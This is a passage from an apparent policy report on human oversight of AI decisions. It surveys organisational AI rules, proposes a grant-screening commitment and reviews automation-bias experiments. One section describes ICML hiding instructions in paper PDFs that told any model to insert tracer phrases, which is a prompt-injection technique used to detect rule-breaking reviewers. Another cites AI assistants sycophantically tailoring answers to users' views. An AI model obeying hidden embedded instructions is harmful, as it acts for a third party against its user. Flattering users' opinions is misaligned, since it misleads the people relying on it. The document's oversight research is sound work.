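The best-known rule, from a 1979 IBM training manual quoted in Bonderud's *AI decision-making*, is that "a computer must never make a management decision", because nobody can hold a computer accountable. The rule forbids offloading, but a manager who signs whatever the computer proposes hasn't broken it. Bonderud, writing on IBM's website, is less strict and answers "Maybe" to the question of whether companies should use AI for such decisions.

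The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the 23 Asilomar AI Principles. The one on human control is that people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". This permits any amount of offloading as long as somebody chose it. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene says "it's not clear what it would mean to violate that rule", because people build AI systems and in some sense delegate everything the systems do. If the foundation's board approved the cut at 40, the 360 unread rejections comply with the principle.

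The National Lottery Community Fund, a British funder, promises in its *AI principles* to "always have a human in the loop". It would break this promise if it ran a tool with nobody involved, but would keep it even if a person only clicked "approve".

### Bans on named uses

HURIDOCS, a human rights organisation, tells staff not to use AI tools for decisions that directly affect people, "such as hiring and performance reviews" (Olgado, *Slowing down without standing still*). A manager who pastes a colleague's self-assessment into a chatbot and asks for a rating breaks this rule, whatever rating she then gives. A ban on use prevents deferring as well as offloading, because there is no AI output to defer to.

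The Institute for Government, a British think tank, does not use AI to "sift, filter or grade" job applications. Those verbs cover the steps between receiving applications and drawing up an interview list, and a similar rule at the foundation would have prevented the ranking. In *Use of AI in funding 2025* (2025), Barnwood Trust makes much the same commitment for grants, promising that people make "all scoring and funding decisions". Because the promise includes the word "scoring", an AI score that counted towards the result would break it, and score sheets with readers' names on them would help to show whether that had happened.

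Animal Charity Evaluators, which assesses and funds animal charities, tells staff to "avoid using AI to assess applications or screen candidates" when hiring, because of the risk of bias. Its policy has no matching rule for its own grants, but staff may give language models only information that is safe to make public, which would exclude much of a typical grant application. This privacy rule incidentally puts some limit on using AI in grant decisions, but it would no longer do so if the organisation relaxed it for a secure system.

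Most research funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, according to DORA, an initiative to improve how research is assessed. Several use it for administrative matching, and one has found it promising for pairing applications with assessors. But this pairing isn't purely administrative, since the choice of assessor can affect the score.

### Duties to review and to use judgement

Other organisations allow AI but require someone to check what it produces. Under the *AI Policy* of DemocracyNext, which works on citizens' assemblies, a team member must have "reviewed, verified, and owned" every output before it goes anywhere. A person can verify a date or a quotation, but there is nothing to verify a judgement call against. Another DemocracyNext rule, that AI shouldn't produce first drafts of research, comes closer to addressing the problem of deferring.

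BetaNYC, a civic technology nonprofit in New York, forbids staff to use raw AI output "wholesale" and asks every project that uses such output to record that a person reviewed it. The *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025) of the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, requires human review of all outputs unless a named board agrees otherwise. These rules are better than most because someone can check whether a record is missing. But a record proves only that a review took place, not that the reviewer did more than defer to the AI.

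AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for accountability in the use of algorithms, tells its staff that if they accept outputs "as they come", they probably haven't engaged critically. It also asks them to consider whether AI is "framing" how they think about a topic, which fact-checking would miss. Editing is a doubtful sign of independence, though, because Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people accept a model's forecasts more readily once they can adjust them slightly. AlgorithmWatch sets no hard rules, but it recommends stricter ones for organisations that can't rely on their staff to share its concerns.

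Draft guidance in the Government Digital Service's *Using AI ethically and sustainably* requires civil servants to use their own judgement and "be ready to explain any decisions made using AI". Free Law Project's *Artificial Intelligence Policy for Use of Third-Party AI Tools and Systems* similarly bars people from submitting work they can't "explain, defend, and take ownership of". A manager can check this by asking questions, which would catch someone who had not read the output but would not reliably catch someone who had deferred to it. Most analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated their agent's arguments when explaining their choices, so a fluent explanation may show only that the person understood the AI's reasons.

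Several governments describe what staff must be able to do. In *Principles for using AI*, the Scottish Government asks that those responsible for a service can understand, challenge and override outputs. New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation, in *AI Guidance Organisational integration is key*, calls for people who understand a system well enough to "genuinely question its outputs". An organisation can have such people without keeping any record of whether they question outputs.

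### Rules that address deferring directly

The clearest rules against deferring come from GPAI Policy Lab, a small group that works on AI policy. Its *Protecting Cognitive Integrity* bars staff from delegating value judgements to AI. They may ask AI for arguments on both sides of a question, but they may not ask it "should we publish this note?" They also may not settle a disagreement by saying that they checked with Claude and it agreed. For reasoning and analysis, they must start thinking before they consult AI. They must stop after spending 90 minutes with AI on the same high-stakes topic without talking to a person.

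Readers of the policy raised some good objections. One pointed out that drafting, asking AI for criticism and redrafting can easily take more than 90 minutes and may improve the argument. The same reader asked whether the ban on starting with AI covers someone who gives it half-formed thoughts and asks for relevant papers. Another thought AI could fairly arbitrate if both sides agreed. The policy also depends heavily on people noticing changes in themselves, but others can more easily see one of its warning signs, which is that a team's written work stays good while its members become worse at defending it aloud.

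In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) wrote rules for reviewers of scientific papers that are closer to what the foundation needs. It assigned some reviewers to a policy that prohibited language models and others to one that allowed them for limited purposes. The permissive policy bans "delegation of judgement and critique" and specifies what that means. Reviewers may ask a model to explain a concept or find related work, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or suggest questions for its authors. All reviewers must read the full main text, but not necessarily the appendices. In the suggested workflow, reviewers write their own summary, overall judgement and three main reasons without the model, then use the model to polish the text.

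The international code for accountants requires them to exercise judgement without "undue reliance on" technology, according to *Potential Ethics Impacts on the Behavior of PAs, Objectivity* by IESBA, the board that writes the code. Chartered Accountants Worldwide's *Technology does not break the Code. But it does test it* adds that the code defines automation bias and treats it as a threat to objectivity. Peres Jorge (2026), a director at the board, dates the code's technology revisions to December 2024. Undue reliance is the right problem to address, but someone still has to decide when reliance becomes undue.

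| Commitment | What it forbids | What would breach it | Where the breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control principle | Offloading that nobody chose | Delegating by accident | A missing approval |
| HURIDOCS's rule | Both, for decisions about people | Using an AI tool at all | Tool logs, if staff use work accounts |
| Institute for Government | Both, for shortlisting job applicants | Letting AI sort or score | Settings of the recruitment software |
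| Barnwood Trust | Offloading, including of scores | Counting an AI's score | Score sheets |
| DemocracyNext | Using output unchecked | Sending out an unread summary | A sign-off, if anyone keeps one |
| BetaNYC | Using output unchecked | Publishing raw output | A missing review note |
| GPAI Policy Lab | Deferring on value judgements | Asking AI whether to publish | Chat histories, colleagues' accounts |
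| ICML, permissive policy | Both | Asking for strengths and weaknesses | Chat histories, which reviewers hold |

Most organisations deal with deferring only through words such as "review" or "judgement". GPAI Policy Lab, ICML and the accountants' board are the clear exceptions, and AlgorithmWatch comes close to being one.

Organisations forbid offloading clearly only when they name a decision, usually hiring and sometimes grants. Many other rules concern documents, such as who checks a text before publication and when to label it as AI-generated. These rules may not cover a ranking that nobody publishes, even if it settles 360 applications. The ICO also expressly allows fully automated decisions that have no legal or similarly significant effect on anyone.

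### Common drafting faults

A vague verb can make a strict promise nearly impossible to break. The MacArthur Foundation, a large American funder, bars staff from using AI for "grantmaking decisions or evaluation" in a policy it last approved in September 2026. Its public promise is looser. In *Creativity and Learning with AI*, Mack and Sears write that the foundation will never use AI to "make a grant" or "write a strategy", then list strategy development among the areas where AI may serve as an input. Both statements can be true, because contributing to a strategy isn't writing it. But two members of staff could easily disagree about whether funding the ten applications an AI ranked highest means using AI to "make a grant". The word "evaluation" leaves less room for disagreement because it more clearly covers scoring.

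Some duties fail because nobody has the time or skill to perform them. Government Communications' *The Mitigating ‘Hidden’ AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) gives the invented example of Sarah, a manager whose organisation requires her to quality-assure an AI's scores for job applicants but makes the training for this optional. She reads each score with the AI's brief rationale, finds both plausible and changes nothing, yet she has complied with the rule. The defence think tank RUSI (2026) requires its staff to apply "critical thought" to all outputs, which is a sensible aim, but a manager can't tell from it how many hours to set aside.

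A rule about final approval covers only the cases that reach the approver. According to the Fair Work Ombudsman's *AI transparency statement*, authorised staff at the Australian workplace regulator make all decisions on compliance, enforcement and entitlements, and AI is "strictly advisory". If such a regulator let AI sort complaints by urgency, staff would still make all the decisions, but complaints at the bottom of the list might wait indefinitely for one.

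People can break a ban on AI use without anyone noticing. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, ICML's organisers, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), checked whether reviewers under the conference's strict policy had kept their agreement not to use language models. They hid an instruction in each paper's PDF telling any model to include in its review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. The chance of any particular pair was below one in ten billion. They found that 506 reviewers had broken the agreement in 795 reviews, and rejected 497 papers as a penalty.

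The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at the conference, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use AI, so the rate among those who had promised not to was higher. The method also mostly catches people who paste in a paper and copy out the result. None of the reviewers under the strict policy had strongly preferred the permissive one, so the rule wasn't forced on people who had objected to it. The figures show that signed agreements are weak evidence of what people did, but not that the ban caused secrecy, since the same people might have used AI anyway.

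Hidden prompts are controversial. One critic in The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* calls them a "poor mechanism" that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review. An employer with a few readers would probably lose more trust than it gained by trying to trap them with hidden prompts. HURIDOCS and AlgorithmWatch began by asking staff which tools they already used, which at least lets an organisation write rules that fit how its staff work.

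Other clauses depend on people reporting their own breaches. At RUSI, staff must tell their managers what they use AI for and immediately report any breach, including their own. Because a breach may lead to disciplinary action, a careful person who slips once has good reason to keep quiet. Free Law Project encourages good-faith reports of errors and keeps an anonymised record of them, which gives people less reason to hide them.

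### A commitment for the foundation

Suppose the foundation wants to promise that "we do not offload decisions to AI or defer to its outputs". That sentence has most of these faults. The clauses below restate it as acts that staff can perform and others can check.

> 1. The board sets the criteria for each round. Staff decide which eligible applications to reject, which 40 to read in full and which 10 to fund. No AI system makes these decisions, and no AI output replaces a reader's own assessment.

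The list includes the rejections, which the old promise left out. The words about a reader's own assessment state the purpose. Nobody could check compliance from those words alone, so clauses 3 and 4 give staff specific steps for achieving it.

> 2. Software may check whether applicants are in our region, and a member of staff reconsiders any result an applicant disputes. Software may choose letters whose wording staff have approved. An AI system may rank eligible applications, but only to select some for a second reading, and staff never see the ranks or scores. It may also give readers notes on the 40 applications they read in full, if each note points to a passage they can check. Staff do not use AI to summarise, score or compare applications in any other way.

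Under this clause, the ranking can save an application from rejection but can't be used to reject one. Because the ranks are hidden, nobody can fund the top ten simply for being ranked there. The notes could still steer readers by drawing attention to some passages and not others, so the clause reduces the system's influence without removing it. The ban on summaries follows ICML's and keeps readers working from the application itself.

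No wording can stop a reader from pasting an application into a chatbot at home, but giving staff an approved use may make private use less tempting.

> 3. A staff member reads each eligible applicant's two-page summary and marks it "reject" or "consider". A second staff member rereads any summary marked "reject" that the AI system ranks in its top 40, mixed with an equal number of other rejected summaries, without knowing which are which. Staff then choose 40 applications, and two people read each one in full, including the budget and accounts. The grants manager allows six minutes for each summary and 20 for each full reading, and postpones the decision date if staff need longer.

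If all 400 applicants are eligible, the first readings take 40 hours. The second readings take at most eight hours, because no more than 40 summaries can qualify and the others bring the total to at most 80. Reading 40 applications in full twice takes almost 27 hours. The total is about 75 hours. One person would need about 13 hours to read only the top 40 applications in full, or 133 hours to read all 400.

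That is a large increase, and a reader who spends six minutes on a summary may miss a good project that is described badly. The foundation should time a trial batch before it publishes any of this. If it can't find 75 hours, it should invite fewer applications or promise less. Mixing in other rejected summaries keeps the second reader from learning which ones the AI favoured, so she can't defer to it.

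> 4. Before seeing any AI output on an application, each reader records a decision and a reason based on the application. After seeing the notes, the reader records a final decision, changed or not, and the passage that best supports it. The software locks the first entry and logs when it shows the notes.

ICML's suggested workflow lets reviewers question a model about the paper before they record their judgement. This clause is stricter because even a helpful explanation could steer a reader. The locked entry lets someone else check that the reader's own view came first. Readers must give the same kind of explanation whether or not they change their minds, because requiring one only from those who disagree with the AI would reward agreement. The reason must be a passage in the application, so "the system flagged it" doesn't qualify.

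> 5. The director may grant an exception to clauses 2 to 4 for one round, in writing and before anyone relies on it. The director must report the exception and the reason for it at the next board meeting. Only the board may allow staff to reject eligible applications unread. Anyone who has used AI outside these rules must tell the grants manager, who will give the application to another reader. We do not discipline people who report this promptly.

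If the commitment gives staff no permitted way to cope with a bad week, they will probably break it. The ICO's policy is a useful model because it names the board that can waive human review and requires that board to log its decisions. Here the director can't waive the rule against unread rejections, because doing so would bring back the procedure the commitment is meant to replace.

> 6. We include this statement in every decision letter to an eligible applicant: "A person read at least your summary before we decided. We used AI to select some applications for a second reading and to suggest points for readers to check." Rejected applicants may ask for the reader's reason. We publish the same statement on our website and list every exception there.

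If the board has allowed applications to be rejected unread, the letter to those applicants would have to change. MacArthur requires disclosure when AI is a primary contributor to written work, and BetaNYC requires it when staff publish AI text with little editing. Neither kind of rule would have required the foundation to mention its ranking, so this clause ties disclosure to the decision. The Institute for Government similarly promises that any publication that is an exception to its ban on AI-written body text will disclose this.

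> 7. Once a year, someone outside the grants team compares the locked entries with the software's logs and tests whether readers notice mistakes in the AI's notes. The board sets the pass mark before the test and publishes the result. If readers score below the pass mark, staff work without the notes in the next round.

The clause sets the pass mark before the test, because an organisation that chooses it afterwards can pass any test. It also states in advance what happens after a failure, when managers will be under pressure to explain the result away.

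> 8. The board reviews this policy after every round, and before it gives the AI system a new task or accepts a new model from the supplier. The supplier's contract requires notice of any model change.

DemocracyNext and the National Lottery Community Fund review their policies at least quarterly, and MacArthur every six months. A review date is easy to check, but a system can take on new work the week after a review, as One New Zealand's marketing agents did. BetaNYC promises to tell members of its online community before its bot gains new capabilities. The foundation needs the same warning from its supplier, because a new model could write quite different notes about the same 40 applications without any change to the screen that staff use.

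## Working procedures meant to keep judgement independent

The foundation's commitment requires readers to record a view before they see the AI's notes and then point to a passage in the application. Experiments on several steps like these have had mixed results.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define the four conditions for effective oversight that the EDPS later adopted:

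- **Causal power:** the person can change the outcome. A broken stop button doesn't count, and neither does an objection that nobody reads.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the case, the system and the likely effects of stepping in.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available course and carry it out. Someone who is exhausted, or so bored that their mind wanders, can't reliably do this.
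- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to do the job properly.

On their account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome. The fourth is separate because a responsible person may still not care, or may use the power to do harm.

An organisation can use the conditions to match the remedy to the fault. The recruiter with 48 seconds for each applicant lacks epistemic access, which a talk about conscientiousness won't give her. The Polish advisers whose managers discouraged overrides lacked causal power, so training them to spot errors would have changed little.

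It is less obvious where deferring belongs. A reader at the foundation might have full authority and the whole file, be well rested and well intentioned, and still go along with the AI. Sterz and colleagues treat this mainly as a loss of epistemic access, because someone who has seen a high risk score tends to notice the evidence that fits it. They also warn that roles can conflict, as they may for a manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against an unfair system.

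The scheme is conceptual, and words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are deliberately left open so that it can apply to different jobs. It can suggest which procedure to try, but only experiments can show whether the procedure works.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In a judgement-first procedure, the reader studies the case and records a decision before seeing the AI's output. This should protect epistemic access, because the reader looks at the evidence before the AI's answer can draw attention to part of it.

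Doctors call interventions of this kind cognitive forcing. They interrupt quick, habitual thinking at the moment of decision, for example with a checklist or a compulsory pause. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI made suggestions, but it was wrong on a quarter of the questions because it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate.

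Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table gives the share of questions on which people identified the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI with an immediate explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
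| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the catch rate, but people who never saw the AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing also didn't raise overall accuracy. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% without it, and that this drop cancelled most of the gain.

The three forcing designs did about equally well, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer judging first to a 30-second wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey would be a poor way to choose between designs.

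People who enjoy demanding mental work seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, they chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement in 11% of their answers with forcing, compared with 2% without it. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient to remove.

### The heart-sound trial

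*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, November 2026) reports a trial of the judgement-first procedure in which 48 people with medical training classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before hearing each recording. The other half first gave their own answer and a confidence rating, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs.

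The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. Participants also saw two visual displays of each sound. For the last ten recordings, the researchers took these displays from a different recording to give an extra sign that the system had badly malfunctioned.

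Average accuracy fell from about 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so accuracy there equals the catch rate. It was 65% in the group that saw the AI's answer first and 52% in the group that judged first. Random guessing would average 50%.

The 13-point gap in the last block doesn't prove that judging first does harm. Going by the reported averages and spreads, a gap that large would arise by chance about 9% of the time. But the same figures are hard to reconcile with judging first having helped by more than about 2 points in that block, and the two groups did not differ significantly over the whole trial.

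The judgement-first group saw the same mismatched displays when giving their first answers, and the accuracy of those answers did not decline significantly across the blocks. This is evidence against the displays having confused people whether or not they had an AI. From the second block on, the group's first answers were also more accurate than the answers they gave after seeing the AI's, so they must have given up correct answers more often than they corrected wrong ones.

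Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers were as good as before. Only 6 of the 48 mentioned unprompted that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly about changes.

The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents still practising under supervision, and only 11 were experienced doctors. Adjusting for experience did not change the result, though a group of 11 could be too small to show a real difference. The participants also had no patient in front of them, and few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases.

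The results of the two experiments may differ because of what the AI gave people to check. In the meal task, the explanation listed the ingredients the AI had recognised, so an attentive person could see that the rice was missing. The heart-sound AI gave only a verdict. A doctor who disagreed could weigh her own impression against the verdict of a system she believed to be 96% accurate, but she couldn't see where it had gone wrong.

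A first entry can be useful even if the reader later abandons it, because someone else can compare it with the AI's answer. Suppose doctors working alone are right 80% of the time, with errors independent of the AI's. If the AI is right 90% of the time, their first answers will match its answers in 74% of cases (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). If it malfunctions and is always wrong, they will match in only 20%. A supervisor tracking the match rate would see the malfunction even if every doctor missed it.

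In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) call this kind of work systemic oversight and distinguish it from checking single outputs in real time. The foundation could do it by comparing readers' first decisions with the ranking they never see. Recording a decision and a reason might take two minutes per reading, or less than three hours for 80 full readings, which is little time for a record that nobody can reconstruct afterwards.

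The foundation could also stop readers from settling their own disagreements with the AI. If a reader wants to change her first decision after seeing the notes, the application could go to a colleague who has seen neither the notes nor her decision. This would make the first judgement harder to abandon, but it would also delay good corrections.

### Explanations

Another common remedy, also aimed at epistemic access, is to have the AI give reasons for its answer, in the hope that people will notice bad ones. But Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people rarely study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

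Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argued that people are more calculating than this. In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In difficult mazes, highlighting the AI's route reduced overreliance because it made the answer much easier to check: following a line takes less work than solving the maze. Explanations did little when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. People also relied less on wrong answers when they could earn more for being right.

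In simplified form, checking is worthwhile if

p × L > c,

where p is the probability that the output is wrong, L is the loss from accepting a wrong one, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that 5% of the AI's notes at the foundation are wrong, and that a reader would spend 30 minutes to avoid relying on a wrong one. Checking a note is then worth 1.5 minutes of her time. If she has to search the accounts for ten minutes, she won't do it. If the note links to the right line and checking takes one minute, she will. But if the system improves and only 1% of notes are wrong, a check is worth 18 seconds, and even the link is no longer enough.

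Romeo and Conti (2025) reached a similar view in a systematic review of 35 studies on automation bias. They concluded that explanations can make users more willing to accept a system but often don't make decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical or too simple may reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI. They favour designs that get people to verify the output.

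The foundation is right to require that each note point to a passage. This will help much more with a claim like "the budget omits staff costs" than with "the hospice is the better choice", which no line in the accounts can confirm or refute.

### Agents that argue both sides or ask first

If hearing only one side is part of the problem, an AI could argue for each option. KIberblick reports that Herdagdelen and colleagues suggest this after the Anthropic trial. They also suggest that an agent could ask for the user's own assessment before giving its view.

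Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) tested a similar idea on questions with right answers. People who had read a story argued about it in front of a judge who had not. Judges chose the correct answer in 74% of cases when one person argued for a single answer, which was correct half the time, and in 84% when two people argued for opposing answers. The advocates were human, but the comparison is close to the one the foundation needs.

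Chenglei Si and colleagues (2023) tested a language model with 80 online participants who were checking facts. People who saw only the model's explanation for its own answer relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing explanations for both true and false reduced this overreliance, but people did no better than those who used a search engine. Thao Le and colleagues (2024) tested a system that gave evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending one. People made more accurate decisions with it than with a system that made recommendations, but they also rejected slightly more good advice.

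None of these experiments involved experts making judgement calls. A direct test would repeat the coin flip from the Anthropic trial with an agent that has a preference but must argue for both options. If the design works, the coin flip should affect people's choices much less.

Even a system that recommends nothing can influence people through the options it mentions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI listed treatment plans for clinicians to consider. Clinicians who saw the list chose one of those plans 38.5% of the time, compared with 15.6% for clinicians without AI. When the listed plans were poor, the share still rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. In another version, the AI listed plans to avoid. When that list wrongly included a good plan, the share choosing that plan fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

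An agent that presents the best case for the hospice and the best case for the orchestra has already limited the choice to those two. Readers should write down the options before they ask for arguments. The agent can also argue more skilfully for one side, and the organisation would have to compare many pairs of arguments to notice.

A system can also hand over its findings without a verdict. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant that investigates alerts for cybersecurity analysts and drafts their reports. The assistant labelled 40 alerts as uncertain. Analysts closed 26 of them as harmless and left only 12 uncertain, so they mostly made the decision it had left open. Analysts who deleted its recommendation kept a median of 94% of its draft, compared with 97% for those who accepted it. People can evidently reject an AI's conclusion and still use its work, but if they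 keep 94% of the text, the assistant has largely chosen which facts the report contains.

Asking for the user's view first has a different problem. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) found that AI assistants tend to tailor their answers to users' stated opinions. A reader who tells the agent she prefers the hospice may get back a well-written version of her own opinion and mistake it for independent support. KIberblick advises people to note which way they lean before writing the prompt. They should keep that note where the AI can't read it.

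Two-sided advice is easy to produce but takes longer to read. If each argument takes three minutes to read, one reader would need four hours to read both sides on 40 applications, so the foundation might save it for the few applications on which its readers disagree.

### Training and warnings

Training could in principle help meet all four conditions by teaching people how the system fails, how to overrule it, how to notice when their attention slips, and what the job is for. The evidence is strongest for training in which people see the system make mistakes.

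Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 participants diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process with an automated aid. Those who saw the aid fail during training later checked more of the information behind its advice, but still not everything they needed to. The training did not remove the risk of following a wrong diagnosis.

Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000) taught students about automation bias before a simulated flight. The training reduced errors of commission but not errors of omission. A plausible explanation is that a student who remembers the training can question a wrong recommendation, but nothing on the screen prompts her to remember it when the aid misses a problem.

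A warning alone takes less effort but is probably less effective. The students in Skitka's earlier experiment knew that the aid could fail, but still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which interventions at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

Laux and Ruschemeier fear that general warnings can also make people distrust good outputs. Describing particular weaknesses is more useful. From "The system misreads accounts in foreign currencies", a reader learns when to check, whereas "AI can make mistakes" applies equally to every note. Organisations should also be careful about opening a training session with the supplier's accuracy figure. Schlicker and colleagues think the 96% they quoted may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

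An afternoon session for six readers might take 18 hours of staff time. It would also go out of date when the supplier changes the model, because the new one may have different weaknesses.

### Personal accountability

An organisation can make a named person explain each decision to someone else. This should give that person a reason to examine the decision more carefully, which supports self-control and may support fitting intentions.

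Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they expected to be held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. In the 1998 simulation, telling professional pilots that they would be accountable made no clear difference, but those who already felt responsible for how they worked with the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. This last finding is only a correlation, and careful pilots may simply feel more responsible.

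Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock (1999) reviewed research on accountability and concluded that it encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people know, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they do not know. People who know what the audience wants to hear tend to say it. The audience should also be well informed and interested in accuracy and in how people reached the decision.

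A foundation director who asks her staff "why did you go against the system?" shows them that she wants them to agree with it. Sterz and colleagues warn that a duty to report every override can also discourage people from correcting the system. The foundation avoids this by asking every reader for a reason, whether or not they agreed with the system.

Accountability also requires real power over the decision. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment on people overseeing a drone that crashed. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between their actions and the crash. Putting a person's name on a decision may therefore do little to make them feel responsible if they could not have changed it.

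The procedure adds little work if readers already write down a reason. It can also lead to stress and defensive decisions, such as funding a safe, well-known charity because nobody will question the choice.

### A second independent reader

A second reader might catch an error when the first defers to the AI. Suppose each reader catches 35% of wrong outputs, as the students in the flight simulation did. If their mistakes are independent, both would miss 0.65 × 0.65, or about 42%, of the errors, so the pair would catch about 58%. If the second reader misses every error the first misses, the pair would still catch only 35%.

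A second person may add little protection when both people see the same output. In the 2000 experiment that tested training, Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid had not flagged and to follow its wrong recommendations. Both crew members saw the same aid, so they had the same reason to go wrong.

The second reader therefore has to work without the AI's output and without knowing what the first reader decided. The foundation has committed to this for rejected summaries, which a colleague rereads without knowing which ones the AI favoured. Its two full readers are less well protected from the AI's influence, because both eventually see the AI's notes. One of them could work without the notes, so that every application gets one judgement the AI hasn't directly influenced.

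Readers can easily lose this independence by chatting about a case. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports that workshop participants wanted to exchange views with other people doing the same job. That is a good idea once both readers have recorded a decision. If they talk earlier, a confident colleague can anchor the other's judgement, just as the AI can.

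In radiology, "second reader" can also mean the AI. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a paper on detecting collapsed lungs, notes that junior doctors may gain most from a correct alert and suffer most from a wrong one. An AI that looks at the image second can catch what the doctor missed, but it doesn't protect her from the AI's mistakes.

A second human reading is the most laborious of these procedures because it roughly doubles the work. An organisation can reduce the extra work by rereading only a random sample, or only the cases where the first reader changed her mind after seeing the AI's answer. The second option misses readers who defer from the start, because they never change their minds, but a random sample can include their cases.

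### Limits on cases per hour

A limit on cases per hour is meant to give readers enough time to form a view, without which they can't meet the other requirements. Time pressure weakens epistemic access, and in extreme cases it also removes causal power, for example if a reader has only a fraction of a second to stop an output.

Faas and colleagues gave people in four workshops 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants had better experiences when they learned what the AI was good and bad at, or concentrated on borderline marks. The workshops were small and did not compare different time limits, so they are better evidence of how such work feels than of how well people do it.

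Tobias Rieger and Dietrich Manzey (2022) gave people either 9 or 4.5 seconds to inspect X-ray images of luggage. People did worse with less time when advice from an automated aid came before their inspection, but not when it came afterwards. This finding is more favourable to the judgement-first procedure than the result of the heart-sound trial, although people working with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone.

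Giving reviewers more time may not keep them alert for errors they hardly ever see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search for tools in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People reviewing an AI that is nearly always right are also searching for something rare. Sterz and colleagues note that dull work can itself undermine self-control, so very long sessions of easy approvals are a bad idea even at a slow pace.

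None of these experiments set a limit for a real office and measured what happened. An organisation can find a starting point by timing several people as they decide a few typical cases properly without AI. If each case takes 20 minutes, staff can meet a target of ten an hour only by skipping most of the work. The manager should reduce the number of cases rather than the time for each, because a limit doesn't work if staff exceed it whenever there is a backlog.

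### The procedures compared

| Procedure | Failure it targets | Strength of the evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Seeing the case through the AI's answer | Mixed: helped with meals, did not help with heart sounds | A few minutes per case |
| A short wait, or output only on request | Accepting an answer at once | One experiment with online participants, in which it worked about as well as judging first | Seconds per case, and some irritation |
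| Explanations | Skipping checks that take too long | Fairly good where they make checking quick, poor otherwise | Extra reading, and more agreement with wrong answers if nobody checks |
| Arguments for each option | Hearing only one side | Promising on questions with right answers, weaker for judgement calls | About twice as much to read |
| Findings without a verdict | Adopting a ready-made conclusion | Some support from one experiment and one workplace | More decisions left to staff |
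| Training with real system errors | Not knowing how the system fails | Small laboratory studies found more checking and some remaining errors | Hours per person, repeated for new models |
| General warnings | Forgetting that the system can fail | Weak | Almost nothing, but may cause distrust of good outputs |
| Personal accountability | Lack of effort | Moderate for students who answered for accuracy, unclear for professionals | Stress and defensive decisions |
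| A second reader who sees no AI output | One person's deference going unnoticed | Sound in principle, but pairs who shared an aid did no better than individuals | Roughly double the reading time |
| Limits on cases per hour | No time to form a view | Good evidence that haste does harm, little on where to set the limit | More staff or fewer cases |

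## Approving the work of AI agents

In the procedures described so far, a person can compare one case with one AI output. An AI agent carries out a whole task, and a person approves some of its actions along the way or the finished product at the end. By then the agent has made many choices that she had no chance to approve.

### Choices inside an hour's work

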